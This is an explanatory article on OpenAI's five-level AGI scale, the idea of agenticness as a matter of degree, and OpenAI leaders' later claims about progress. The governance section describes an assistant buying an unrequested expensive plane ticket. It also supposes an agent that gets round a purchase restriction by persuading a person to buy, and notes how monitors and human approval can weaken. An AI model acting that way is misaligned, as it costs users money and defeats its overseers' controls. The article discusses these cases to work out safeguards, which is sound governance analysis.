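# OpenAI's five levels toward AGI and its view of agenticness as a matter of degree

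## What are OpenAI's five levels, and where did they come from?

OpenAI has a five-step scale for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The steps are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Bloomberg reported the scale in July 2024. Although the scale lists agents as a step to reach, a white paper that OpenAI staff had published seven months earlier described being an agent as a matter of degree.

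### AGI as a milestone

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its mission is to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. The definition is about work, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking the way people do.

The definition is still hard to apply. "Most" could be measured in jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and a system might do nearly all of a bookkeeper's tasks but none of a plumber's. "Highly autonomous" has no threshold either. Other people define AGI differently. Even Bloomberg's story on the levels describes it roughly as computers that do a better job than people on most tasks, which leaves out both autonomy and economic value.

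The charter's wording had been public for years when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it did not settle whether the model counted as AGI. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

A yes-or-no milestone also gives a company nothing to report until it reaches the milestone. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A company that sees progress this way will want names for some of the earlier points.

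### How the driving levels work

The term "self-driving car" has a similar problem, since a car may drive itself on the highway and still need a human in town. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, deals with this by sorting driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes them in *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, the human drives and watches the road the whole time. A Level 0 car offers only momentary help, such as a warning or an emergency stop. At Level 1 the system continuously handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. From Level 3 upward, the system drives. A Level 3 car still needs a person who will take over on request. A Level 4 car does not, but it drives itself only within limited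 service areas. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere in any conditions.

SAE's levels of driving automation are defined by the role the driver and the system are each designed to have, not by how well either performs it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The level depends on which feature is on, so one car can operate at different levels during the same trip.

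Axios likened OpenAI's scale to schemes of this kind in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, its July 2024 summary of the news. The likeness is loose because OpenAI's levels describe what a system can do without specifying who supervises it. An AI agent that asks a person to approve every purchase and one that spends money without asking could both be at the third level. On the SAE scale, that kind of difference is mainly what separates the levels.

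### The July 2024 report

OpenAI presented the five levels to its employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Rachel Metz, with Shirin Ghaffary, reported the scale for Bloomberg on 11 July in *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward "Human-Level" Problem Solving*, which the technology site TechCentral reprinted.

OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up the levels, which the company considered a work in progress. It planned to gather feedback from employees, investors and its board, and might adjust the levels over time. It also planned to share them with investors and others outside the company, so from the start they were for communicating with outsiders as well as measuring progress internally.

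At the meeting, executives told staff that OpenAI believed it was at Level 1 and on the cusp of Level 2, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg. Bloomberg had a weaker source for a demonstration at the same meeting, a person familiar with the discussion who was not authorized to speak to the press. This person said the leadership showed a research project involving GPT-4 that OpenAI thought displayed some new skills rising to human-like reasoning. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally.

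Around the same time, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*, that aimed at human-level reasoning. The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested that the demonstration to staff might have used Q* methods, though Bloomberg reported no such link.

If the anonymous account is right, OpenAI rated itself at Level 1 while showing its staff something that looked like early Level 2. That is consistent with being "on the cusp". It also suggests that OpenAI based the rating on its released products rather than its most advanced internal work, though Bloomberg did not report how the executives chose the rating.

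### The levels one by one

Metz described the levels in the story's text, and Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that gave each level a shorter label. Axios listed those labels.

| Level | Name | Bloomberg's description | Label in OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | The kind of AI available in 2024, able to converse with people | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools | Human-level problem-solving |
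| 3 | Agents | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | Systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Can come up with new innovations | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Can do the work of an organization | AI that can do the work of an organization |

At Levels 1 and 5 the two versions agree. In between they come apart, sometimes by a lot.

Bloomberg's description of Level 2 oddly combines a high human standard with easy tasks. A doctorate normally shows that someone can handle hard problems in one field, and it isn't obvious what it adds on basic ones. The short label omits both the doctorate and the word "basic", so "human-level" could mean the level of an average adult or a leading specialist. Bloomberg also specifies that the person has no tools, presumably meaning no computer or reference books, but doesn't say whether the AI may use them. The Decoder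 paraphrased the level as solving problems as well as a human with a PhD "without additional tools", which could apply to either the person or the AI, and left out "basic".

The short label and Bloomberg's description differ more at Level 3. A program that books one restaurant table on request has taken an action, which might be enough to fit the label. Bloomberg describes an agent that works for several days on someone's behalf, which means keeping track of a goal, noticing when something has gone wrong and carrying on without fresh instructions at each turn. "Several days" could also use a definition. Read literally, it means elapsed time, but a fast system might do a person's week of work in an hour, and it would be strange to rate it lower for that.

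The two descriptions of Level 4 differ in who does the inventing. In Bloomberg's description, the AI comes up with something new itself, while under the short label it only has to help someone else do so. Plenty of software, including a good search engine, aids invention in a weak sense.

The differences between versions matter mainly because OpenAI's leaders later announced reaching certain levels, and whether they were right can depend on which version you use.

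### One job at five levels

Suppose a company wants a new cobalt-free material for the cathode (the positive side) of a lithium-ion battery. This example is not OpenAI's, but it helps show what each level adds.

A Level 1 system can talk about the subject. It can explain what a cathode does and why manufacturers would like to avoid cobalt, and it can summarize a paper the chemist pastes in. This saves the chemist some reading, but the chemist still does all the work.

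A Level 2 system can also work things out. The chemist might ask how much charge a gram of lithium iron phosphate, an existing cobalt-free cathode, could hold in theory. Each unit of the compound can release one lithium ion and one electron, so a mole of it carries 96,485 coulombs. A mole weighs about 158 grams, and one milliamp-hour is 3.6 coulombs, so the answer is 96,485 ÷ (3.6 × 158), or about 170 milliamp-hours per gram. A person with a doctorate and no tools could work that out. A harder problem would be to use test data to find out why a cell is losing capacity, but there too the system would stop once it had answered the question.

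At Level 3 the chemist can hand over a job, such as finding the ten compounds most worth making among two hundred candidates. The system sets up the simulations and restarts the ones that crash. It looks up ingredient prices, discards a few candidates that are too expensive to produce, orders samples, and returns days later with a list. Unlike a Level 2 system, it can persist at a task and act outside the chat window. A person still supplies the candidates and the criteria for choosing among them.

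On the stronger reading of Level 4, the system supplies the idea. It proposes a compound that wasn't on anyone's list, perhaps from a family of materials no one had considered for batteries, and gives a reason to expect it to work. On the weaker reading, "aid in invention", the system would only need to suggest additions to the chemist's list, which a good Level 2 system might be able to do.

Level 5 covers the rest of a battery company's work. The company has to decide whether a cobalt-free cathode is worth pursuing, raise the money, get the material through safety testing, build a plant and persuade carmakers to buy. It also has to keep these efforts from working against each other, which is much of what organizations are for. It is unclear how big an organization OpenAI had in mind, since even a two-person bakery is one.

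A system need not meet the lower levels to reach a higher one, although the order of the levels suggests it. For example, a specialized model that generates crystal structures can suggest new compounds, which would put its output at Level 4, but it would fall short of Level 1 if it couldn't hold a conversation.

### No test, no pass mark

Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported a rule for rating a system like that. A Tom's Guide journalist offered one in *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, writing that a Level 5 system needs all the abilities of the earlier levels plus broad intelligence. This reading is sensible, but nothing in Bloomberg's report supports it.

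The reports also contain no test for the levels. They include no set of problems that a reasoner must solve, no standard for how new or useful an innovation must be, and no required success rate. An agent that completes a three-day job one time in five can, in some sense, do three-day jobs, but it would be unreliable. Axios suspected at the time that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

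As far as outsiders have seen, OpenAI's scale consists of five names with a phrase or a sentence for each. SAE's document on the driving levels, by comparison, runs to 41 pages, much of it on borderline cases. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, does not count as driving automation, because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

The term AGI also appears nowhere among the five levels. Goldman (2024) pointed this out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, published in Fortune the day after Bloomberg's story, and wondered whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 or at some Level 6 still to come. The Decoder and Tom's Guide both put it at Level 5, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the charter. A system might run an entire insurance claims office but be worse than people at most other work. Another might beat individual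 people at most kinds of work but be very bad at coordinating hundreds of projects at once.

In 2024, whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered legally. OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had done so, Goldman noted, and Microsoft's licenses and commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. The five levels would have given the board little help in making that decision.

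### Has OpenAI published the scale?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the five levels itself. The document with the short labels is OpenAI's own, but the public knows it through Bloomberg. The levels do not appear in OpenAI's charter or in its post on safety and alignment, even though the post argues that AGI is one point in a series and a list of points would have fitted well there. In *Our principles*, an April 2026 statement of the company's current thinking, chief executive Sam Altman repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but neither defines AGI nor mentions the levels. Outside researchers still treat the scale as an internal document. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), a proposal for rating how far AI systems direct themselves, calls it OpenAI's "internal roadmap" two years after the all-hands meeting.

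OpenAI's leaders have since named the levels in public, but the company hasn't published a text defining them. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a system must be able to act for "several days" or just act at all, or whether OpenAI ever made the adjustments it said it might.

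## What does it mean to say that agenticness is a matter of degree?

OpenAI's scale has a level called "agents", but there is no publicly known rule for when a system reaches it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argued that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems. It instead used the term agenticness for the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...".

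"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" uses the term "agentic AI system" for a system with a lot of agenticness. "Agentic" works like "tall" in that no particular height makes a person tall, yet we can easily see that one person is taller than another. Agenticness is harder to compare than height, though, because it has four parts.

### Why refuse to draw a line?

Shavit and colleagues start with the agents of science fiction, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which can carry out more or less any task. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They describe this large gap as a difference in several abilities, each of which can improve gradually. Developers were already letting language models run code, which helps the models work independently, and browse the web, which helps them adapt. Each addition makes a system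 somewhat more agentic, and picking one as the moment it becomes an agent would be arbitrary.

Even if agenticness is a matter of degree, a dividing line could still be useful. Water warms gradually, and it still boils. Similarly, a system might at some point become reliable enough to leave alone overnight, and people could reasonably want a word for systems past that point. Shavit and colleagues come close to using such a point in their introduction, where they distinguish agentic systems from image generators and question-answering models, partly because a reasonable user could trust an agentic system to act alone in certain circumstances.

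### The four components

*Goal complexity* covers how hard a system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a classifier that can only label the same questions "programming" or "law".

*Environmental complexity* is how complex the environments are in which the system can succeed. Environments are more complex if they span several fields, involve several parties, require work over a long time or call for outside tools. In the white paper's example, a system that plays every board game expertly ranks higher on this measure than one that plays only chess.

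*Adaptability* is how well the system handles unexpected situations. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than automated systems that follow fixed rules, because a person can deal with a request nobody anticipated.

*Independent execution* is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision. For example, a car at Level 3 of the SAE driving scale, which can drive itself in some circumstances, has more independent execution than a car that always needs a human driver.

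According to Shavit and colleagues, agenticness does not imply that a system is conscious or that its interests matter morally. An agentic system does not have to choose its own goals, and they generally have in mind systems that pursue goals people have set. It does not have to look or behave like a human, although a human-like appearance may lead people to overestimate how agentic it is. It does not need a body either, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots.

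"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also separates agenticness from performance on a given task and from generality, meaning the breadth of what a system can do. A model might translate paragraphs better than its predecessor without being any more agentic, though the paper acknowledges that such improvements can "unlock" the ability to act as an agent. This separation is hard to maintain because the paper's definition of agenticness includes the range of goals a system can achieve, as part of goal complexity, and how reliably it achieves them, as part of independent execution.

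### Comparing three systems

One of the white paper's examples is a scheduling assistant built on GPT-4 that arranges meetings for a customer. Shavit and colleagues don't rate it against other systems, but their components of agenticness suggest roughly this comparison with a chess program and a chatbot that only answers questions.

| Component | Chess program | Question-answering chatbot | Scheduling assistant |
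|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | One goal, though a very hard one for a human | Questions in many fields, some of them hard | One kind of goal, fairly easy for a human |
| Environmental complexity | A closed game with fixed rules | Many subjects, but one conversation and no outside tools | Several people, their calendars and their email, over days |
| Adaptability | Handles new positions but not new rules | Handles unexpected questions | Can suggest another time when someone declines |
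| Independent execution | Plays a whole game alone | Answers, then waits for the user | Sends invitations itself, if allowed |

The chatbot is ahead on the range of its goals, and the chess program is ahead on independent execution. Deciding which is more agentic overall requires weighting the components, and Shavit and colleagues give neither weights nor a total score. Suppose the chatbot gets 4 points for goal complexity and 2 for independent execution, and the chess program gets 2 and 4. With equal weights, they tie at 6. Doubling the weight on goal complexity puts the chatbot ahead by 10 to 8, and doubling the weight on independent execution instead reverses the result. Without weights, one system is clearly more agentic than another only if it is ahead on at least one component and behind on none.

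Even the white paper isn't entirely consistent about this. It describes Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as belonging to an earlier generation of agentic systems, but treats question-answering models as more limited. That ranking makes sense if independence counts for a lot, but the definition doesn't include that weighting.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of a similar set of dimensions. They keep goal complexity, make generality a separate dimension, and add autonomy and "efficacy", a system's power to affect its surroundings.

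| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on all four dimensions, and higher than each on at least one. Waymo scores higher than AlphaGo on all four. The other three of the six possible pairs have no overall winner. For instance, Waymo beats Claude on autonomy and efficacy but can only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each system's "agentic profile" as a four-sided shape instead of adding up its scores. The scores are their own judgments, not test results.

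Efficacy adds something missing from the white paper's list. Environmental complexity is about how complicated the surroundings are, which can be quite different from how much is at stake in them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a doctor with one that administers treatment through medical devices. Both tasks could be equally complicated, but a mistake by the second system could hurt someone before a doctor sees it. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in Nature in August 2026, includes the same four dimensions.

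### Who should have stopped the plane ticket?

Shavit and colleagues mainly want to work out who should take which precautions. In their central example, a user outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Four parties could have prevented this. The model developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following the user's goals. The system deployer, which builds and runs the product around the model, could have blocked the model from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system with known reliability problems spend money. And the airline could have required a human to consent to the purchase.

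Because all four could have done something, each can blame the others, and the blame may land on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. If everyone had agreed beforehand on what developers, deployers and users should do, it would be easier to see who had fallen short. They offer seven practices as a start:

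1. Test whether the system suits the task.
2. Limit what it can do, and require approval for important actions.
3. Give it sensible default behavior, such as asking when the user's wishes are unclear.
4. Let users see its actions and reasoning.
5. Have a second AI system monitor it.
6. Make its actions traceable to an accountable person or organization.
7. Make sure people can shut it down.

None of these precautions requires deciding whether the cheesecake assistant is an agent. Treating agenticness as a matter of degree helps most in deciding how much of each precaution the assistant needs.

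Some precautions need strengthening as a system becomes more agentic. A simple program with no purchasing function can't buy a ticket, but a more agentic system with the same restriction might email a person and persuade them to buy it, so the deployer also has to control whom the system can contact. Human approval can also become less reliable as the number of actions grows, because someone asked to approve two hundred a day may just click "yes" without thinking about each one.

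More agentic systems are also harder to shut down. Suppose a user stops a scheduling assistant after it has sent two of five invitations. The assistant needs a fallback, such as a prepared message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen. For a longer and more varied task, the fallback may itself need to be a fairly agentic system.

### How small errors add up

Rare mistakes also matter more when a system takes many steps without help. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing 10 steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. It falls below 50% at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, the system would need about 99.9% reliability per step, which means making a tenth as many errors.

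Shavit and colleagues describe an early deployer that built an agent to troubleshoot problems with Amazon's cloud service and tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Such tests help, but a system can do well on every part and still fail when it has to chain them together. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the whole job in realistic conditions.

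The calculation underestimates the success rate of systems that notice and correct their mistakes. If a monitor or a human reviewer catches and repairs only half the errors, reliability per step rises to 99.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. That is a large gain, though about 39% of attempts would still fail.

### Able to act, or allowed to?

The main objection to the scheme is that independent execution seems to mix what a system can do with what people permit it to do. It is defined as how far a system *can* reliably achieve its goals with little supervision, which sounds like capability. But the example is a Level 3 car, and the SAE levels describe the roles that designers give the car and the driver. If the deployer of the cheesecake assistant makes it ask for approval before every purchase, the model is as capable as before, but the product needs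 more human involvement. It is unclear whether the assistant has then become less agentic.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid the problem by treating autonomy as a design choice. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate, they take one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then vary the user's role:

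- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on request.
- As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent does most of the planning and work.
- As an *approver*, the user only supplies things like passwords and signs off on important actions.
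- As an *observer*, the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

Under this definition, a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It has more autonomy than a much better-equipped agent that keeps asking for feedback.

Their proposed way to measure autonomy, however, does depend on capability. An evaluator runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a chosen success threshold. An agent that never asks for help but keeps failing would therefore get a lower level than its design suggests. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which depends on both its design and its ability.

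In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) score capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5, with capability setting the upper limit on permission. They apply these scales to two systems the company has deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It has C4 capability, enough to plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, but it runs at A3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. It runs at the lower level because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. Its component agents also keep their reasoning to three or four steps, since language models are less reliable over longer chains. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a four-step chain succeeds about 96% of the time.

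The other system answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations. It is capable of C3 work, which includes taking actions, but runs at A2, where it only gives advice. Engineers can't easily undo a mistake about the size of a piece of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that a company can have good reasons to run a system below its capability, which a single score for independent execution would hide. They don't show that independent raters would agree, since there are only two cases and the company did the rating itself.

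Shavit and colleagues could reply that they wanted a shared vocabulary for discussing responsibility, not a way to measure agenticness. They note that many or all of their practices would apply under other definitions of an agent. They also address permission separately, in the practice of limiting actions and requiring approval. And it matters little to the person who lost money whether the assistant was unusually capable or the deployer trusted it too much.

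This is a good reply for the discussion they wanted to start, but it works less well once someone turns the vocabulary into a rule, such as "more agentic systems need stronger safeguards". If requiring approval makes a system less agentic, the system would then need weaker safeguards under this rule, which could perhaps mean removing the approval requirement. To avoid this circularity, a regulator would have to assess capability first and then decide on permission, much as Zheng and colleagues do.

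### Later attempts to draw lines

Many later researchers also treat agenticness as a matter of degree, though some use this view to argue for firmer limits than Shavit and colleagues did. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a "sliding scale" according to how much of a program the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the output determines which path the program takes, how it uses tools, and whether it continues. At the top, the model writes and runs new code.

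They examine 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. Some benefits, such as efficiency, grow too, but they find no clear benefit in going all the way to full autonomy. Their evidence comes from research literature and product descriptions, not accident rates, so it gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't show how much. Control over the program is also not the only source of danger. A system that writes its own code in a sealed simulation would be at the top of their scale, yet it could do less damage than a lower-level agent with access to your bank account. Feng and colleagues accept that carefully developing fully autonomous agents may be justified in closed environments like this.

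Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks the spectrum needs a lower boundary. Bent points to two papers from the same AI conference that both call their systems agents, although their methods have little in common. One is about language models that work together on medical decisions, and the other is about systems that learn games like hide and seek. Bent would reserve the word for systems that have a lasting effect on their environment, pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the state of their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner meets these criteria, but a simple chatbot doesn't. Bent rates systems above the boundary by degree on five dimensions, including "temporal coherence", the ability to stay consistent over time by using memory.

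This makes the word clearer, but hard cases remain. Bent counts language models with access to tools as an edge case that depends on the details of each system, and by late 2026 a great many AI products use such models.

People also draw a line between agents and non-agents for practical reasons. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents, describes agents as having four graded properties "to a significant degree", but its compilers still had to decide which products to include. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses the white paper's four components and then classes ChatGPT on its own as not agentic. Such a line may be convenient for a particular purpose, but it doesn't follow from the components.

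Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, have since collected tests and measures for Bent's five dimensions. One is the "loop rate", which measures how often an agent repeats itself without making progress. An agent that takes 20 steps but reaches only 5 different states has a loop rate of 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Autonomy is harder to measure. Lassiter and Bent set out three rival scales, one based on the tasks the system can do alone, one on the AI's role and one on the user's role. They agree with Feng and colleagues that capability tests aren't enough to measure autonomy, since an agent's score on a set of tasks doesn't show how much involvement it requires from its user.

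## What have OpenAI's leaders said about the level reached?

In July 2024, OpenAI's executives said the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Its leaders have occasionally named a level in public since then, but they have talked much more about AGI in general. Readers can easily mistake those general remarks for claims about a specific level.

### Level 2 in the autumn of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the model from its Strawberry project. o1 plans its approach before answering and can explore several options, whereas GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, started answering immediately. At a T-Mobile event in San Francisco on 18 September, Altman said o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. That step had taken a while, but Altman found Level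 2 exciting because "it enables level three relatively quickly".

Axios did not report any test behind this rating. Altman likened o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and expected it to improve about as much as the later GPT models had. He seems to have thought of a level as a range that systems enter at the bottom and move up through. Bloomberg's description of Level 2 reads more like a threshold, which a system meets by solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate.

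By November Altman had dropped the word "beginning". Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, interviewed him that month, and the transcript is in Ochtarcus' *How To Build The Future*. Altman said OpenAI thought it had reached Level 2 with the o1 release. He also went through the higher levels in his own words:

- Agents go off and do longer tasks. They may interact with an environment many times, work together, and ask people for help when they need it.
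- Innovators are like a scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period and figures it out.
- Organizations do the same at the scale of a whole company. Altman called this level "slightly amorphous".

Altman's version of Level 3 doesn't require several days of work. It also allows an agent to ask for help, so a system could qualify while scoring only moderately on independent execution as the white paper defines it. For Level 4, he uses the stronger reading, in which the system makes the discovery itself.

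Altman expected OpenAI to reach Level 3 faster than people thought. He had long assumed that moving on to Level 4 would be much harder and would need at least some medium-sized new ideas, but a demonstration at a recent hackathon had made him less sure. A startup had used o1 to repeatedly improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) until a shape that couldn't fly had competitive lift. Tan thought this sounded like Level 4. Altman replied that this demo and a few others had convinced him that people could get a huge amount of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

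That is some way short of saying OpenAI had reached Level 4. The model was operating design software that the startup had already built, so the demo fits the short label, "AI that can aid in invention", better than it fits Altman's description of a scientist.

### Agents and innovators without the numbers

Tan interviewed Altman again in June 2025, and Singju Post has a transcript. This time Tan brought up the scale, calling AI agents "level three AGI". Altman didn't repeat the label. He compared using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Deep Research, its tool for longer research tasks, to having a "very junior employee" who can work on something for a short period. He said that much of the world's computer work comes in chunks of a few hours.

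Altman didn't announce in this exchange that OpenAI had reached Level 3. Bloomberg's description of that level involves several days of work, so a few hours would also be too short.

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", from the same month, roughly follows the order of the levels without mentioning them. He wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025 and that systems that can come up with novel insights would probably follow in 2026. These sound like Levels 3 and 4. He then wrote that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, but OpenAI's scale has no level for robots.

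In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that computers could now "converse and think about hard problems", which are the skills of the first two levels, in order. It complained that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

### AGI in the Microsoft contract

Altman told Tan in 2024 that OpenAI created the levels because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word". He also told Tan that OpenAI basically knew what to do to build AGI, though it would still take a huge amount of work. In August 2025 he said AGI was not a very useful term.

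OpenAI couldn't stop using the term "AGI" because it was in the company's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a more precise definition than the charter's.

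According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This definition has very little to do with the charter or the five levels, and a Level 1 chatbot with enough subscribers could meet it.

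In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

That arrangement lasted about six months. Under new terms from 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

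### "Welcome to the AGI era"

After the clause was removed, OpenAI's leaders could talk about reaching AGI without contractual consequences. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three company goals, including giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also divided OpenAI's history into phases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The company first did foundational research, then built a product business, and was now trying to make advanced AI cheap and useful for everyone. Unlike the five levels, these phases describe the company's work rather than what its systems can do.

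In August, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). Brockman went further a week later, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report on the briefing from The New Stack, a technology site, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger but was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

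Asked if Astra could herald AGI, Brockman said "I think it might be about this model", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). This was his personal judgment, and he declined to make an official one. Siegler thought he was treating AGI as a marketing term. That's a bit harsh, since Brockman admitted how vague the word was, but a claim this vague is also very hard to disprove.

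Altman was less celebratory that week, telling Axios (2026) that the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He didn't say which capabilities he meant, so his description might fit a system at Level 2 or at Level 4.

None of these reported remarks from 2026 names a level. OpenAI also didn't mention the five levels in a long post about progress on automating research, which it published three days after the Astra launch. This doesn't show that the company has dropped the scale, because its leaders give a lot of interviews and may well have used it in some of them.

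### An intern, then a researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September post, says the company now has one. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

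The intern looks much like a Level 3 system for one kind of work, and the researcher could be a Level 4 system, though OpenAI doesn't draw either comparison. Its definition of an intern is clearer than the descriptions of Level 3 about task length, which it measures by the time a person would need rather than the time the agent takes.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of coding-agent effort for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

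A follow-up post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human intervention:

| Task | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
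| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the last figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. OpenAI said in the September post that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

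OpenAI warns that the rise since March doesn't necessarily mean the agents doubled in ability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If the share of easy tasks grows from 5% to about 43%, their overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, the same rise that OpenAI reported. The figures could also understate the improvement if the tasks within each time band got harder. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on.

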